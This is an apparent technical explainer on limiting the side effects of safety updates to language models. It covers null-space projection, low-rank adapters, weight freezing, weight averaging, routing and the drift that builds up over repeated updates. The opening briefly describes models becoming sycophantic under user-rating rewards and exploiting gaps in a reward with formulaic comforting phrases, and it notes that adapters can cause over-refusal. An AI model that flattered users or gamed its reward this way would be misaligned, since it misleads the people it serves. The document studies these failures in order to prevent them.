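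Rewarding the replies that users like can make a model sycophantic, because people often like being agreed with, even when they are wrong or unwell. This happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, partly because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Clinicians' guidelines are a better basis for a reward, but RL will teach the model to exploit whatever they leave out. If a guideline gives credit for naming the user's feelings, the model may begin every reply with "That sounds really hard", which soon stops being comforting. Clinicians also often disagree about which replies are desirable, so a grader that copies one clinician's judgement will often contradict another's.

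Instead of scoring these conversations, the developer could try to keep the model's replies as they were, using replay data and a KL term on ordinary emotional prompts. This requires a reference version whose replies are worth keeping, but nobody has to judge which reply is best. It can't improve the support a model gives, and it doesn't help with the replies that the update has to change. For those, somebody still has to decide what a good reply is, usually without knowing what happened to the user afterwards.

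## Can the update be confined to part of the model?

Better data and rewards make damage less likely, but they still let every weight change. A developer can also restrict the update by blocking some directions of change, training a small removable addition, freezing important weights or blending the new weights with the old. Blocking and removable additions have largely preserved mathematics and coding ability in models with 7 to 14 billion weights. There is much less reason to expect them to protect emotional support, because the papers introducing them neither sampled nor tested it.

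### Null-space projection

A language model is a stack of layers. Much of a layer's work is multiplying a list of numbers k, called activations, by a matrix of weights W to produce Wk. Adding an update Δ to W changes the result to Wk + Δk, so the update has no effect on that input if Δk = 0.

Null-space projection removes from an update the part that would change the model's response to a chosen set of ordinary inputs. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* applies this idea to RL, in a method called NSPO:

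1. The developer runs the reference version on 1,000 examples of common-sense tasks, mathematics and code, and records the activations that enter each weight matrix. These become the columns of a matrix K.
2. The developer breaks KKᵀ down into perpendicular directions. Each has an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the activations extend in that direction. The directions with eigenvalues above 0.0005 become the columns of U.
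3. The developer forms the projector P = I − UUᵀ, where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged.
4. The model trains on safety prompts with GRPO, and the developer multiplies every gradient by P before changing the weights.

For example, if a layer has one output and two weights, and all ordinary activations lie along the direction (1, 0), then UUᵀ keeps the first coordinate of a gradient and P keeps the second, so the safety gradient (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). For the ordinary input (2, 0), a step along the original gradient would change the output by 3 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 6 times the step size, while a step along the projected gradient would not change it. The projection also slows safety learning. The step's effect on safety, measured by its dot product with the original gradient, falls from 25 to 16.

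Sun and colleagues' method, SAVeR², corrects a safety step only when it would harm reasoning. For example, if the safety step is (3, 4) and the reasoning direction is (1, 0), the two directions agree, so the step is unchanged. SAVeR² protects the reasoning score while allowing it to rise, but NSPO keeps the model's responses the same, even where a change would improve them. NSPO needs its ordinary examples only once, before training, whereas SAVeR² trains on reasoning problems throughout.

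The guarantee in the null-space paper follows from ΔK = 0. Since (W + Δ)K = WK, each layer gives its old output for every sampled input, so the next layer also receives its old input. If the developer projects the updates to all the trained matrices, the whole model's output on the sample therefore stays the same, however many steps the training takes. The paper also proves that a small enough projected step never makes the safety objective worse, but this guarantee is weak because a step of zero would also satisfy it.

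NSPO used about 11,000 examples, or 40% of the public safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The other methods used all of it. The next table gives average results on seven tests of harmful answers and on seven tests of general ability. BFPO and W-DOOR are earlier methods designed to balance safety and usefulness.

| Method | Llama3-8B, harmful (%) | Llama3-8B, ability | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, ability |
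|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7 | 43.6 | 10.7 | 58.9 |
| NSPO | 3.1 | 43.0 | 3.2 | 59.1 |
| BFPO | 6.7 | 44.2 | 8.0 | 59.1 |
| W-DOOR | 6.3 | 40.8 | 3.8 | 42.5 |
| DPO, safety labels | 4.3 | 38.9 | 11.3 | 58.5 |

NSPO made both models the safest on average, with little loss of ability. BFPO preserved slightly more of Llama's ability, but Llama gave more than twice as many harmful answers as it did with NSPO. NSPO also adds little training time. On Qwen, each training step took 102 seconds, compared with 94 for GRPO without any protection and 129 for GRPO with a KL penalty.

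An experiment without the projection suggests that the projection was responsible for the result. GRPO alone made the models safe but reduced their abilities, and adding a KL penalty restored the abilities but lost much of the safety. This evidence is not conclusive, because the balance between safety and abilities depends on the strength of the penalty, which the paper gives as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another. A better-tuned penalty might have come closer to NSPO.

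The average also does not show Llama's largest loss, which was on AlpacaEval, where its win rate fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. AlpacaEval compares a model's replies to general instructions with those of an older model, and is the closest of the seven tests to ordinary conversation. The reward came only from a safety classifier, and none of the fourteen tests measures refusals of harmless requests.

### Where the guarantee stops

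The exact guarantee requires directions that no ordinary activation uses, and there may be none. Llama3-8B's activations are typically lists of 4,096 numbers, and a thousand examples contain many more than 4,096 tokens, so their activations together probably extend at least slightly in every direction. The method uses the threshold of 0.0005 to treat the weakest directions as empty, so the update can slightly change the responses to sampled inputs.

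The proof also assumes plain gradient descent. Most developers use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately and can turn a safe step into an unsafe one. Suppose the protected direction is (1, 2). The step (2, −1) is safe because its dot product with that direction is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0. If the optimiser rescales the step to (1, −1), the dot product becomes −1 and the response changes. Projecting the step again after the rescaling would fix this.

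Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that null-space methods have a deeper flaw. They study the reverse problem, in which ordinary fine-tuning damages safety. Training may begin in a direction that avoids the sensitive weights, but the gradient changes as the weights move and can turn training towards the sensitive ones. In their theory, the distance moved along the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that distance, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

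This objection seems too strong against NSPO, which applies the same projector at every step, so the combined change still has no effect on the sampled inputs. But Springer and colleagues are right to worry about a path that is checked only at its start, and their argument does apply to abilities outside the sample, whose sensitive directions the projector doesn't protect. In the example with two weights, the ordinary input (1, 1) lies partly outside the protected direction, so the projected gradient (0, 4) changes the model's response to it by 4 times the step size.

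The obvious remedy is a larger and more varied sample, but safety training can no longer use the directions that the sample protects. The null-space paper reports that safety declines as the sample grows, though its detailed results for Qwen show only a weak trend. Across six safety tests, the average rate of harmful answers was 9.3% before training. After training, it was 4.1% with 512 examples in the sample, 4.9% with 1,024, 4.8% with 1,536 and 4.5% with 2,048. Samples of this size and kind evidently leave enough unprotected directions for safety training to reduce harmful answers.

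Emotional conversation could be harder to protect, because its inputs resemble the ones the update has to change. Suppose the activations for a message about grief lie along (1, 0) and those for a message about suicide are (0.8, 0.6). If the grief message is protected, the update can act only through the second coordinate. To change the reply to the suicidal message by the same amount, the update has to be 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as large as it would be without that protection. If the suicidal message is (0.99, 0.14), the update has to be about seven times as large, and it may then do more damage to everything the developer left out of the sample.

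The mathematics does not exclude such conversations. The developer could run the reference version on long exchanges with bereaved or lonely people and record the activations at every token. As with replay data, somebody would first have to check the sampled replies for faults. NSPO's sample contained only common-sense tasks, mathematics and code, and the reasoning problems SAVeR² protects come from mathematics, code and other subjects. Their results are therefore no evidence that projection protects emotional support or long conversations.

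### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) limits how many directions an update can use, without choosing which ones. The developer freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the adapter's rank, and α sets how strongly the adapter acts. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the savings are large:

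| What the developer trains | Weights trained | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| The full matrix | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| An adapter of rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| An adapter of rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |

At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. Multiplying A by the activations gives one number, which measures how far the activations point in the direction set by A. The adapter then adds B, scaled by that number, to the output. Such an adapter could detect something that dangerous requests have in common and push the model towards refusing.

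Xue and Mirzasoleiman's adapters kept reasoning close to its original level, while full training on the same refusals did not. They also wanted to know how small an adapter could be, so they first measured how full training had changed a 14-billion-weight model. In most layers, the change was spread over the equivalent of about 40 to 100 directions. Earlier research had suggested that one or a few directions control refusal, so most of this change looked unnecessary.

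They then varied the adapter and compared the models after each of ten passes through the data. A rank-1 adapter gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on competition mathematics and close to the best on doctoral-level science. Adapting one of the three matrices in each layer's feed-forward block worked about as well as adapting all three, and better on code. Adapting 16 of the model's 48 layers was nearly enough if they were in the middle of the stack. Adapting early or late layers gave clearly worse results.

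A low rank doesn't guarantee a narrow effect. If A points in a direction shared by nearly all prompts, an adapter of rank 1 could make the model refuse nearly everything. Every training example in this experiment was a refusal. The tests covered harmful questions, mathematics, science and code, so a model that also refused to discuss a user's divorce could have passed all of them. The safety tests also excluded jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

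An adapter that leaves a model's other abilities intact may also have failed to change its safety behaviour. This happened when Xie and colleagues trained an adapter on refusals the model had not rewritten. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's adapter did work, and the results may differ because Xie and colleagues used a compressed model and different training settings.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a theory of when adapters should work, based on a much simpler model with one old task and one new one. Full training fits the new task perfectly but forgets the old one, because it clears away every weight that the new task doesn't need. An adapter has only r directions to spend. It fits the new task first, and only the surplus goes towards erasing the old one. The loss on the old task is then at most about

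C × (r − r_new) / D_old.

- C is the error of a model that has learned nothing.
- r_new is the number of directions the new task needs.
- D_old is roughly the number of directions over which the old ability is spread.

With one surplus direction, the largest possible loss is 83% of C if D_old is 1.2, but less than 1% of C if D_old is 118.5. Adapters should therefore suit cases where the new behaviour is simple, such as refusing, and the old ability is complicated, such as reasoning. In a simulation with D_old at 1.2, no adapter rank gave good results on both tasks.

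In a test on a real model that fits the theory, Xue and Mirzasoleiman used adapters to make Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct safer and found no good balance between safety and the ability to follow instructions. They suggest that following instructions is simpler than reasoning and so spread over fewer directions. That is a guess, since they didn't measure the dimension of either ability, and this model was also far smaller than the others. The result is still a reason not to assume that an adapter that preserves mathematical ability will also preserve conversational ability. We don't know how many directions supportive conversation uses, and a crisis update that teaches warm, varied replies would need more directions than one that teaches refusal.

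The clearest benefit of an adapter is that the developer can remove it and get back the exact reference version, because the original weights never change. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) describes safety adapters as "plug-and-play" for this reason, and trains them on safety data alone, whereas training all the weights usually requires mixing in ordinary tasks. A developer can also serve the old and new versions side by side from one copy of the main weights. Removing the adapter undoes a bad update but doesn't repair it, so the old unsafe behaviour also returns.

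### Freezing the weights that reasoning depends on

Another approach is to work out which weights matter most for reasoning and train only the others. RPSA (reasoning-preserved safety alignment), as Xie and colleagues describe it, chooses them using the diagonal of the Fisher information. For a weight θᵢ, this is

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log π(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²],

where E is the average over reasoning prompts x and the model's responses y. A large Fᵢ means that a small change in the weight makes the model's usual responses much more or less probable. Changing the weight by a small amount δ produces a KL divergence of about ½ × Fᵢ × δ². If one weight has a Fisher value of 4 and another 0.01, changing each by 0.1 gives 0.02 for the first and 0.00005 for the second. The developer would freeze the first and train the second.

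Freezing the weights with high Fisher values treats each weight separately, although weights act together. Suppose a layer's output depends only on the difference between two weights. Raising both by the same amount would leave the output unchanged, but both have high Fisher values, so freezing would rule out this change, while projection would allow it. Freezing can also protect too little. If earlier layers change, a frozen weight receives different activations, so its contribution to a proof may change.

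Freezing the weights identified with an ability does not always preserve it, though the evidence comes from the reverse problem of protecting safety from later training. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes a study in which freezing the neurons most important for safety did not generally stop later training from undoing it, presumably because the remaining weights could produce the same change in behaviour. Reasoning may be different, since it seems to involve more of the model.

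The same review describes a method that freezes a model's middle layers to preserve safety, and these are also the layers where Xue and Mirzasoleiman's adapters worked best. Both results suggest that the middle layers matter for safety. If reasoning also depends heavily on them, freezing them to protect reasoning would confine the safety update to layers where it works less well.

### Averaging the old and new weights

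A developer who has already trained an update can weaken it without further training, by averaging each weight with its old value:

W(λ) = (1 − λ) × W_old + λ × W_new.

The formula gives the reference version at λ = 0 and the full update at λ = 1. With an adapter, it simplifies to W_old + λ(α/r)BA, so λ scales the adapter's strength.

Averaging the old and new weights helps if the first part of the move from old to new brings most of the safety gain and little of the damage. In an idealised case, reasoning is best at the old weights and safety at the new ones, and each declines with the square of the distance from its best point. A model that is a fraction λ of the way from the old weights to the new ones then has 1 − (1 − λ)² of the safety gain and λ² of the reasoning loss.

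| λ | Share of the safety gain | Share of the reasoning loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 6% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 56% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

s1.1-32B lost 30.9 points of reasoning when Huang and colleagues trained it on DirectRefusal. If it followed this curve, a half-and-half average would lose only 7.7 points but give harmful answers 15.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% after the full update. The figures for the average are illustrative. A real model may stay unsafe up to some value of λ and then begin to refuse almost everything, so the developer has to test several values.

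Researchers in image recognition were using averaging by 2022 to make a network better at a new task while keeping its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture. In 2024, Lin and colleagues, who had measured the abilities that chat models lost through RLHF, compared averaging with many other remedies and found that it gave the best trade-off. Using different values of λ for different layers improved the result further. Their models had 3 and 7 billion weights and did not write long chains of thought, so the curve for a current model could have quite a different shape.

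Unlike projection, averaging shrinks every change equally, including the ones the developer wanted. Getting three-quarters of the safety gain with a quarter of the damage to other abilities may be worthwhile for an update on school-level chemistry questions, but probably not for one on suicidal users, because the missing quarter of the gain consists of replies to people in danger.

### Leaving the weights alone

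The most confined update changes only the system prompt and leaves the weights alone. It takes effect at once, needs no training, and is as easy to withdraw as an adapter. But the system prompt comes before every conversation, so changing it can also affect replies that have nothing to do with safety. An instruction to take signs of distress seriously may lead the model to offer a hotline to someone who is only tired. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing models to be warm also tended to make them less accurate.

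An instruction is safer if the model receives it only when it applies. ThinkSafe's instruction to refuse worked because the developer had already separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. In a live product, a classifier has to sort each message as it arrives. Instead of adding an instruction, it can then send the message to another model, which is called routing.

OpenAI introduced routing of this kind in ChatGPT in September 2025. When the system detected signs of acute distress, it passed the message to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI said it did this because its reasoning models applied safety guidelines more consistently. The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was answering if they asked.

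Routing leaves the original model's abilities exactly as they were, because nobody has retrained it. It also leaves the original model's faults. If the router catches a share s of the dangerous messages, the rate of unsafe replies to them is

H = (1 − s) × H_original + s × H_safer.

Suppose the original model replies unsafely to 20% of such messages and the safer model to 2%. A router that sends 90% of them to the safer model lowers the overall rate to 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%. More than half of the remaining unsafe replies come from the 10% of messages that the router misses.

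The opposite mistake is much more common, because at most 0.09% of ChatGPT messages fall into the categories that OpenAI's October 2025 update targeted. Suppose again that a router catches 90% of these, and that it wrongly reroutes 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, it would reroute 81 correctly and 999 wrongly. About twelve of every thirteen rerouted messages would come from people who didn't need a different model. OpenAI has not published its router's error rates, so the real proportion could be much better or worse.

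For those people, the change can be larger than retraining would have caused. Someone who has talked to one model all evening about their mother's death might mention the morphine and get the next reply from a model with a different tone and habits. That reply may be good, even better than the first model's would have been, but the user did not choose the model that wrote it. If the next message is about the funeral flowers, the first model may answer again.

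A developer who tests only the original model will find no regression, because its weights have not changed. The loss appears only when the tests go through the router, as users' messages do. A wrong routing decision would be less jarring if the router switched on a safety adapter instead of a different model. Most of the weights producing the reply would then be the same as before, though the adapter could still make the reply colder or more evasive.

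## What happens after many updates in a row?

Confining an update limits the damage it does, but a deployed model gets many updates. Losses too small to notice in any one update can add up, and later rounds of training can undo earlier safety gains. In experiments with two to six rounds, some later rounds erased most of an earlier round's gains, while others did no harm.

### How small losses add up

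If each update reduces an ability by 0.5% of its current level, the model keeps 0.995¹², or about 94%, of that ability after twelve updates. A model that began by solving 80% of a set of mathematics problems would then solve 75.3%. No single update would lower the score by more than 0.4 percentage points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance on a test of a few hundred problems.

A developer who compares each version only with the one before, and accepts losses of up to one point, will approve all twelve updates. If the developer compares each version with the original model instead, the third update fails because the score has fallen from 80% to 78.8%. The developer still needs the comparison with the previous version to see how much of the loss came from the latest update. The third update did no more damage than either of the first two. Withdrawing it would bring the model back within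 the margin but leave almost no room for the next update.

A fixed reference version goes out of date when the intended behaviour changes. If the developer decides that the model should stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons, every later version will do worse than the reference on test items in which a teenager asks for it. The remedy is to remove those items and keep the reference, because adopting the newest version as the reference would also mean accepting every accidental loss up to that point.

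The 94% figure applies only if every update lowers the score. If each one raised or lowered it by 0.5% at random, the typical change after twelve updates would be about 1.7% (0.5 × √12), and a gain would be as likely as a loss. Safety updates are probably less random than that, since training on refusals tends to make refusals more common each time.

### Which version should training stay close to?

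The same choice of reference arises during training, because a KL penalty also needs one. For example, the original version might answer a harmless request 90% of the time, and each update might make refusals somewhat more common.

| Version | Answers | KL divergence from previous version | KL divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | – | – |
| After one update | 80% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
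| After two | 67% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| After three | 53% | 0.04 | 0.45 |

A penalty for moving away from the latest version would be small for each of the three updates, although together they moved the model about ten times as far as one did. This is because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the weights. Twelve equal steps in the same direction produce about 144 times the divergence of one step, while twelve unrelated steps produce only about 12 times as much.

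Penalising distance from the original version limits the total change over many updates, but it also limits changes the developer wants. In the nerve-agent example, with a penalty of β = 1, the best version still complied 36% of the time, and further rounds with the original as the reference would not lower that. If the developer makes the latest version the reference before each round, compliance falls to 17% after the second round and 7% after the third.

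*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that, once training has converged, i rounds with a reset reference have the same result as one round with the penalty for moving away from the original model reduced from β to β/i. After twelve such rounds, the penalty is effectively a twelfth as strong, so it limits both wanted and unwanted changes less.

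Advice conflicts on whether to reset the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference can dominate training until the model hardly changes, and recommends periodically replacing the reference with a recent version of the model. Ackermann and colleagues found that such resets improved results on a summarisation task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that resetting makes the penalty less effective at preserving the original model's abilities, and favours keeping the reference fixed and either strengthening the penalty or stopping training earlier.

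The disagreement comes mostly from different aims. Someone teaching a model to reason better wants it to change a lot, whereas a safety-only update should leave most behaviour unchanged. A developer could partly meet both aims by applying the KL term only to harmless prompts, as ThinkSafe does, and using the original version of the model as the reference. Replies to dangerous prompts could then keep changing. None of the experiments below tested this.

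### Safety training in several rounds

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the SAVeR² team) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two rounds of safety training, SFT and then DPO. They repeated both rounds with orthogonal gradient projection, which removes the part of each safety step that would affect the model's performance on a small sample of ordinary examples. Higher scores are better throughout.

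| Test | Original | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | SFT, projected | SFT and DPO, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 67.3 | 57.1 | 43.3 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.1 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 70.9 | 70.0 |
| Safety, harmful requests (StrongReject) | 56.6 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 94.8 | 94.5 |
| Safety, stereotypes | 89.9 | 89.1 | 72.6 | 92.5 | 88.1 |

Without projection, SFT raised safety on harmful requests by 41 points but lowered instruction-following by 10. DPO then raised safety by less than three more points, while lowering instruction-following by another 14 and the stereotype score by 16. A developer who tested only harmful requests and general knowledge would have judged both updates successful.

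The losses from the two rounds weren't additive, though. DPO alone lowered Llama's IFEval score to 41.2, slightly below its score after both rounds. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SFT alone lowered the score by 7.0 points and DPO alone by 1.1, but the two in succession lowered it by 12.4. So a developer can't predict the total loss from a series of updates by testing each one separately on the original model.

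Projection prevented most of the damage and balanced safety with general ability better than replay did. Replay, which mixed in 10,000 general examples, kept Llama's IFEval score at 59.2 after both rounds but left its score on harmful requests at only 75.7. The protected directions have to be kept up to date. After a single DPO round, Qwen answered 3.4% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly when Sun, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the directions every five steps, and 1.5% when they calculated them once, about the same as with no projection. Recalculating the directions before each update would protect the abilities the model still has, but wouldn't restore those it lost in earlier updates.

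Whether safety gains survive later updates depends partly on how strong they were. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of goals, one goal after the other, using DPO and adapters. They updated the reference model for each round of training but always scored the trained model against the original. The score is the share of response pairs for which the model favours the better response more strongly than the original did, so 50% means no change.

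| Data | First goal | Second goal | First goal's score after round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 67.0 | 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 67.3 | 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Following instructions | Honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 |

Helpfulness training left safety intact on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the safety signal in the data was very strong, and reduced but did not eliminate it on HH-RLHF. Safety training lowered helpfulness by about ten points on both datasets. These scores come from the probabilities the model assigns to fixed responses, not from text it generated, so users might notice a smaller or larger change.

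Bhandari and colleagues also compared the direction of training in the second round with the direction that would have served the first goal, and found the two almost exactly at right angles in every case. Projection would have had very little to remove, yet some of the gains still faded. They measured only the adapter's weights at a few points in each run, and small conflicts can add up over hundreds of steps. Still, something else probably contributed, such as the lack of any examples of the first goal in the second round.

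Training a model for one safety goal can also worsen its performance on another. Arif and colleagues trained their prefix for Llama-2-7B to reduce toxic language, then gender bias, then compliance with harmful requests. They report the result after two rounds separately from the result after three.

| | No patch | After toxicity | After bias | After harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic rate (%) | 100 | 43 | 58 | 85 |
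| Gender-bias score (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Safe replies to harmful requests (%) | 10 | – | – | 94 |

By the end, the model had lost about three-quarters of its improvement on toxicity. Replaying toxicity examples while training on bias didn't help, since the toxic rate was 58% with or without them. Freezing each finished prefix and placing a new one beside it didn't help either, and the toxic rate was 93% after three rounds. These losses may be unusually large because the prefix is only 50 trainable tokens long, and an update to the weights would have more room for several goals.

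In the longest of these series, *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained in six rounds, in this order: general instructions, human-like answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, a further safety dataset and truthfulness. The paper reports the average change in scores on earlier goals from the round that trained each one to the end of the series, but not the scores after each round. A language model judged the replies.

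| Training | Change in earlier goals | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| One goal after another | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| With replay | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| All six goals at once | – | 57.0 |

LifeAlign combines replay with two other measures. It gives less weight to response pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and it edits each round's weight change before adding it to the model. The editing keeps only the main directions of the change and halves any part that overlaps with earlier rounds. If earlier changes lay along (1, 0) and the new one is (3, 4), the model receives (1.5, 4). With replay and editing but no reweighting, performance on earlier goals changed by −0.01, so the editing seems to be the main reason those goals are preserved.

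A developer could use the simpler method in the last row of the table, which is to keep the original version and, for every release, train it on all the safety data collected so far. This takes more computing each time, a large mixture may do more damage than a small one, and replies written by later versions may be less familiar to the original. But it performed about as well as LifeAlign, and no losses can pass from one release to the next because each release has been through only one round of training.

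### Adding separate updates together

A developer can also train several updates separately from the same version and add their weight changes together. This takes very little computation with adapters, but the combined model may not behave as the separately updated models did.

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured this by predicting the merged model's output. If ℓ₀ is the original model's score for a possible next token (the logit, from which it calculates the probability), and ℓ_a and ℓ_b are the scores with each change alone, simple addition predicts

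ℓ_a + ℓ_b − ℓ₀.

They then divided the merged model's distance from this prediction by its distance from the original. A higher ratio means the merged model was less predictable, but not necessarily worse. For a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, the ratio on programming prompts was 6.0 percentage points higher when they combined code with safety than when they combined code with mathematics. On mathematics prompts there was no difference.

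The size of the gap also depends on the format of the test. On a set of public programming prompts the gap was 6.9 points, but it shrank to 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the template used in training. In a chat template that the adapters had not been trained on, it was 12.5. Developers should therefore test a merged model in the format its users' conversations take.

Updates can do harm even when their effects add up exactly as predicted. Suppose a model refuses a harmless question 2% of the time, and each of three safety adapters raises the log odds of refusing by 1. Each adapter might pass its own test, because alone it raises the refusal rate only to about 5%, but two together raise it to 13% and all three to 29%.

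Merging adapters can also damage other abilities. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), adding four adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its score on school mathematics from 70.7% to 60.3%. Halving the changes the adapters made to the weights brought it back to 70.5%. With a defective adapter in the set, the loss was 21.7 points instead of 10.5. Halving a safety adapter would also weaken its effect on safety, just as averaging old and new weights does. *LoRI* (2025) reports that directly merging adapters for language, mathematics, code and safety damaged code and safety most, and that sparser adapters interfered with each other much less.

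Averaging patches gave Arif and colleagues their worst results. With the average of their three prefixes, the toxic rate remained at 99% and the model replied safely to only 8% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than with no patch.

### A moving average as an anchor

An exponential moving average of the weights is a compromise between a fixed reference and the latest version. The developer keeps a second copy of the model, which starts at the original weights, and updates it regularly:

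average(t) = η × average(t − 1) + (1 − η) × W(t).

W(t) is the model in training, and η, a number just below 1, sets how slowly the average follows W(t). The developer can release the average or use it as the reference for a KL penalty, as in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026).

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) used averaging to protect safety while training on ordinary instructions. With standard settings, 16% of the trained model's replies to harmful prompts were unsafe. Better settings, such as a lower learning rate and larger batches, reduced this to about 5%, and averaging reduced it to about 3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the settings.

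Over many rounds, the original's share of the average shrinks, falling to η^t after t steps. With η = 0.9 and one step per release, the original makes up 28% of the average after 12 releases and 1.5% after 40. Averaging slows the drift but doesn't limit it, so it can't replace tests against a fixed version.

### When later training undoes a safety update

Safety training also has to hold up through updates made for other reasons. The 16% in Kim and colleagues' experiment came from training a safe chat model on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions. Training on Alpaca, another collection, produced 18%, while training on 15,000 examples from a third, ORCA, produced 0%. Kim and colleagues counted a reply as safe if it contained a standard refusal phrase. This test is crude, but the contrast is large enough to show that the choice of data matters.

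In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models on a series of ordinary subjects. The training examples that changed the weights most also eroded safety most, and pulled the models back towards their behaviour before safety training. Filtering out these examples preserved much more of the safety training without any new safety data, and the models still learned the subjects reasonably well.

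Another remedy is to mix safety examples into the data used for other training. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and scored the harmfulness of its replies from 0 to 4. The score was 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 chosen at random, and 1.19 with 150 refusals spread across different kinds of harm. With 1,000 examples, the score fell to about 0.5, but adding too many made the model refuse harmless requests.

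If the developer does neither, it may have to repeat the safety update after each major change, and each repetition can reduce the model's reasoning or conversational ability. Training to restore those abilities may then weaken safety again, as de la Fuente and Conmy found.

When a model's weights are public, people other than its developer do much of the later training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 models derived from four small open ones. Organisations may adopt such models without repeating the original safety training, so the paper proposes a patch that they can add without any training. A safety update from the original developer wouldn't automatically reach these derived models.

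### Why outsiders can't track one live model

No developer appears to have published comparable scores for one deployed model across a long series of updates. OpenAI's addendum on the October 2025 update, the most detailed account of a safety update to ChatGPT, compares only two versions.

Outsiders can't combine such reports to track a model across many updates, because the tests change. Developers replace a test when they discover a new kind of failure or when models come close to full marks. Suppose one report shows a rise from 80% to 90% between versions A and B, and the next shows a rise from 50% to 60% between B and C on a harder test. Version C may be better than A at everything, or it may have lost some of what the old test measured. Somebody would have to run A and C on the same test to find out.

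The developer can do this if it has kept A's weights. Outsiders usually can't, because they can't run new tests on old versions that companies have withdrawn.

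## How can a real loss be told from noise?

Suppose a developer runs the reference version and an update on the same 1,000 problems and gets scores of 70% and 68%. The update may have damaged the model, or the gap might disappear if the developer ran both versions again. The developer can't tell which from the total scores alone, but can often find out by comparing the two versions' answers to each problem.

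### Negative flips

A negative flip is a test item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. The total score changes only by the difference between the numbers of positive and negative flips, so an update with 300 of each leaves it unchanged.

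Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted flips between successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They credit Yuqing Xie and colleagues with introducing the concept of negative flips to language processing in 2021, and cite Apple's MUSCLE (2024), which trained an adapter to reduce them.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Negative flips | Share of old correct answers lost |
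|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 277 | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 365 | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | +3.1 | 31 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MBPP (code) | +2.2 | 26 | 10.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 248 | 55.2% |

On 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, Llama's score barely changed, yet the new version lost 277 correct answers and gained about 259. Many of these answers were probably guesses, because MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options, the models had to answer without reasoning first, and the old version was right less than a third of the time. On GSM8K, where Qwen2.5 was already right on about nine questions in ten, very few answers flipped. These were general upgrades, so we can't infer from these counts how many answers a safety-only update would flip.

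### Can a developer predict which items will flip?

If a developer could tell from some property of a reply that the old version would have done better, they could send the request back to it. Sheng and Lu looked for such a signal in five updates within model families and in the much larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. They used two tests each of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

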